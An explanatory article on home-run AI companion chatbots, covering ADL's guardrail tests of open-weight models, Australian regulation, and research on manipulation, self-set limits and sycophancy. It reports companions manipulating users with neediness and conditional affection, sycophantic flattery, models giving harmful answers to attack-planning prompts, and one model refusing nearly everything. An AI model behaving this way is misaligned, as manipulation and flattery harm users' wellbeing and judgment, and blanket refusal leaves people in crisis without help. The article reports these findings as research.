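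Reports and corrections depend on many people using the same service. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in three months, and each could have revealed a fault that the company could then fix for everyone. When a model fails on a home computer, usually only the user sees it, and she may not recognize it as a failure.

### What open models refuse

The protections inside the model vary too. For ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that fights antisemitism, sent ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. The prompts asked for such things as Holocaust denial, instructions for explosives, and the addresses of a city's synagogues with the nearest gun shops. The team searched the 1,700 answers for phrases typical of refusals, evasions ("for educational purposes only") and harmful content, and combined the results:

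**Guardrail score = a × share refused + b × (1 − share harmful) + c × (1 − share evasive)**

Refusals of the most dangerous prompts counted for more in the score. Among the open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. On average, the open models gave harmful answers to the synagogue prompt 44% of the time and to a prompt about untraceable guns 68% of the time.

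The researchers also tested two closed OpenAI models. GPT-4o's score of 94 supports the view that closed models are safer, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4. ADL suggests this is partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. In this test, the choice of model mattered at least as much as whether people could download it.

A model that refuses every prompt also gets a perfect score. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b came close, scoring 99 by refusing nearly all of them, so ADL left it out of most of the results. A flat refusal is a poor answer to someone who says she wants to die, even though it is a good one to someone who wants to build a bomb. The keyword list could also misjudge a caring reply because it counts "suicide" as a harmful word, although people reviewed some of the answers.

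ADL calls the study exploratory and acknowledges that it used few prompts and did not report the models' settings. ADL sent the models single questions through their APIs, without a companion's character card or months of chat history, so the scores reflect what developers trained into the models. The scores give a home user a rough idea of which models refuse to help with violence, but not of which would help the user in a crisis.

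### Rules written for providers

The Australian inquiry shows what a regulator can achieve when there is a company to question. By the time eSafety published its findings in March 2026, Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and closed its chat to Australian users under 18. Chai had stopped offering free access there. Nomi had promised better age checks and added a hidden instruction for every companion to reject child sexual abuse and encouragement of self-harm.

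Chub AI blocked Australian users on October 1, 2025, and eSafety counted its withdrawal from the country as a positive development. The formal notice is dated October 16, so it cannot by itself have caused the withdrawal, but earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted it. Before withdrawing, the company told Australians who searched for certain companions that the law restricted some content and added, "Please use a VPN".

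After Chub AI's withdrawal, Australians who lost access could still, in principle, download similar models and run them at home, where the regulator would have no company to send a notice to. All of Chub AI's models were versions that hobbyists had retrained and shared publicly, although the company had trained 56% of them further.

Rules for providers assume that the provider and the user are different parties. A regulator can demand a provider's records and fine it for breaches, by up to A$49.5 million in Australia. A woman who runs a companion chatbot for herself is both provider and user. Requiring her to check her own age or report her own conversations would achieve little, and a regulator could verify that she had done so only by inspecting her computer.

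The law can still apply in other ways. Australian criminal law covers child abuse material made with AI, no matter who owns the computer used to make it. Governments can also regulate developers, and ADL wants them to require independent audits of models, including open ones. But an audit covers the model as the developer released it, and users can weaken a downloaded model's safety training. Open models' licenses often forbid misuse, but ADL points out that developers have no way to enforce them.

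Liability also becomes less clear. If a company's companion encourages someone to kill himself, his family can sue the company. If he ran the companion at home, the possible defendants include the model's developer, the hobbyist who retrained the model and the volunteers who wrote the chat program. The developer is most likely to have money, but it could argue that later changes to the model, or the character the man wrote, caused the harm.

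Privately run chatbots can also hurt people who never use them. Someone could ask a home model for help planning an attack on a synagogue or producing sexual material about children. US companies must by law report child sexual abuse material they find on their services, but nobody looks for it on a home computer. The case for letting people take risks with their own lives does not extend to these uses.

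### What users gain

Chatting without a supervisor also has advantages for most users. The clearest is privacy, since three of the four companion services in Australia (all except Chub AI) used people's conversations to train their models.

People who love an AI companion gain continuity when they keep the model on their own disk, because it doesn't change unless they change it. In the posts analyzed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), users whose companions had changed after an update described feeling manipulated and "pushed away".

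She also gains some freedom from manipulation. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them and offered love only on condition of the user's investment. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Another user suspected that the platform sent unprompted messages partly to nudge people to chat. A user who runs her chatbot at home can turn such messages off and rewrite a needy character.

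Some users are also better judges of their own needs than a company is. Chai told eSafety that it deliberately avoids software that flags negative emotion because it considers such software inappropriate for fiction. Chai has an interest in saying so, but a filter may be unable to tell a despairing character from a despairing writer, while the writer knows whether the despair is her own. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers showed 22 people the strategies a chatbot had been using with them. Twelve then wanted constraints they could control themselves, such as telling it to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". A company could not set that rule for them because it would not know when they were tired.

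### One more message

A person can know what is good for her and still do something else, like the smoker in Knox and colleagues' example. If she runs her own AI companion, she can change its settings to suit what she wants in the moment as well as what she wants on reflection.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the conflict mathematically. In its example, a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she would have preferred him to move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The model concerns streams of posts or videos, but it can be applied roughly to the replies in a chat.

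The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each reply, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and if it does, she continues without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It remains interested after each reply with probability q, and while it is interested a reply is worth v to her on average. Each reply also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she opens the chat at all, then on average:

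**Net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)**

**Length of chat = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)**

The first term in each line covers the part of the chat she wants on reflection, and the second covers the part after the point where she would rather have stopped. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten replies on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Replies she wants | Further replies | Net benefit |
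|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | −4 |

In the third row she reads 14 replies and gains 1. She could also read 14 replies from a more interesting companion with no moreishness, but she would want all of them and gain 7. No one could tell the two chats apart by length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so profit doesn't cause the problem they describe. They point out that a browser plug-in that a person installed to re-rank content for herself would have the same problem if it learned only from her clicks. A home user who judges her companion chatbot by how long she talks to it would make the same mistake.

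The model gives less reason to worry about persistent harm. The user's reflective side foresees the wasted time, so in the last row she would never open the chat, and on average she is never worse off than without it. But this depends on her judging herself correctly. If she believes that p is 0.8 when it is 0.9, she starts a chat expecting to gain 1 and loses 4. The model also treats each item as independent of the previous ones, which is a poor description of a conversation.

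### Limits people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested how well people foresee their own behavior and whether they can restrain it. The experiment followed about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app on their phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly gave 60% of them a feature for setting their own daily limits.

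People with the feature used these apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day over 12 weeks. 78% of them set limits strict enough to matter and kept them into the final weeks, though nobody paid them to do so. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People without it foresaw most of their future use, underestimating it by only about 6 minutes a day.

The team also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day.

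Individuals differed widely from that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that the excess was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. A company that imposed the same limit on everyone would annoy the first group for little benefit and might still be too lenient with the second.

Anyone could switch these limits off permanently, but only about 4% did. Changes took effect only the next day, and when time ran out, most people had to wait before getting more or could not get more at all. A small obstacle between the impulse and the next message may therefore be enough to keep people from abandoning a limit. A home chat program could create one by delaying any change to a time limit or a character until the following morning.

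The result may not fully apply to AI companions. The study paid people to keep the app installed and led them step by step through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. Companions can also send messages pleading with users by name, which social media apps don't do. No trial seems to have tested self-set limits on AI companions, but one user's account in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) is encouraging. The user describes turning a favorite character into an "accountability partner" that made it easier to step away, adding that "it only works because I set those limits myself".

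Obstacles can also be too strong. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) review earlier tools and find that people often ignore weak limits and abandon strict ones, and that users of one tool tended to start with difficult settings and drift toward easy ones. They then had 46 people use three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One version opened on recommendations, one opened on a search box, and one let people switch between the two. The switchable version gave people a greater sense of control and satisfaction, and fitted their goals better. They could turn to the recommendations at any time, but they could also start by searching for what they had come for. A week with each version is too short to show whether they would have drifted later.

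### Asking for a blunt companion

A time limit doesn't change what a companion says, but users can write instructions to change that, and many already do. About 8% of the discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were about custom instructions to make a chatbot less sycophantic. One user had told a chatbot to challenge "my faulty reasoning".

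Such instructions can work well on large, recent models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models, some open-weight, over five messages. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in or flattered in 64.4% of the conversations without the instruction and in 7.4% with it. But the instruction also made it colder. In a second set of conversations, which tested whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings, its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

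A longer instruction that also asked for warmth avoided most of this drawback. It reduced sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on, and those models almost never ignored or distorted the user's feelings. The researchers had tuned the wording to their own test, so a user's own version would probably work less well.

Telling a smaller model not to be sycophantic may not work. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged between two parties, one of whom was the user. The instruction had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that fits on a home computer, and it made the much larger GPT-4.1 biased against the user. Qwen2.5-7B is also older than the models in *FIGS*, so the result could be due to its age, its size or both.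 Either way, a home user should test whether her instruction has any effect before she trusts the companion's praise.

If the instruction works, she may not like the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a persona told to value accuracy over agreement kept 81.9% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with 59.6% for the same model without instructions. But when 200 people discussed political topics with one of four personas, those who got the accurate one were less satisfied (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less. They also lost confidence in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the model without instructions, an effect that may be healthy but is unpleasant.

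The researchers assigned these personas, and a woman who had chosen her own blunt companion might value its honesty more. But she can also delete the instruction to be blunt when she least wants to hear that she was wrong. On a company's app, she could often change her own settings too, but not any restraints the company had built in. The screen time experiment suggests that she would do better if the deletion took effect the next day.

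All of these methods rely on the user recognizing the problem in a calm moment. Many people who stay up too late chatting do, as do probably most who are tired of flattery, but someone whose considered judgment has changed along with her impulses does not. For example, a user who has become convinced that her companion is conscious may decide, on reflection, that limiting their time together would be cruel.

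Such a person may need somebody else to notice, but outside control also has drawbacks. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI for people with cognitive impairment, describes support for conversational limits and for prompts that direct users back to other people. It also warns that users can lose their say over their own information when caregivers operate the controls. A home user could restore a little supervision without a company by asking a friend to keep the password to her AI companion's settings, but she would have to ask while she still thought she might need the supervision.
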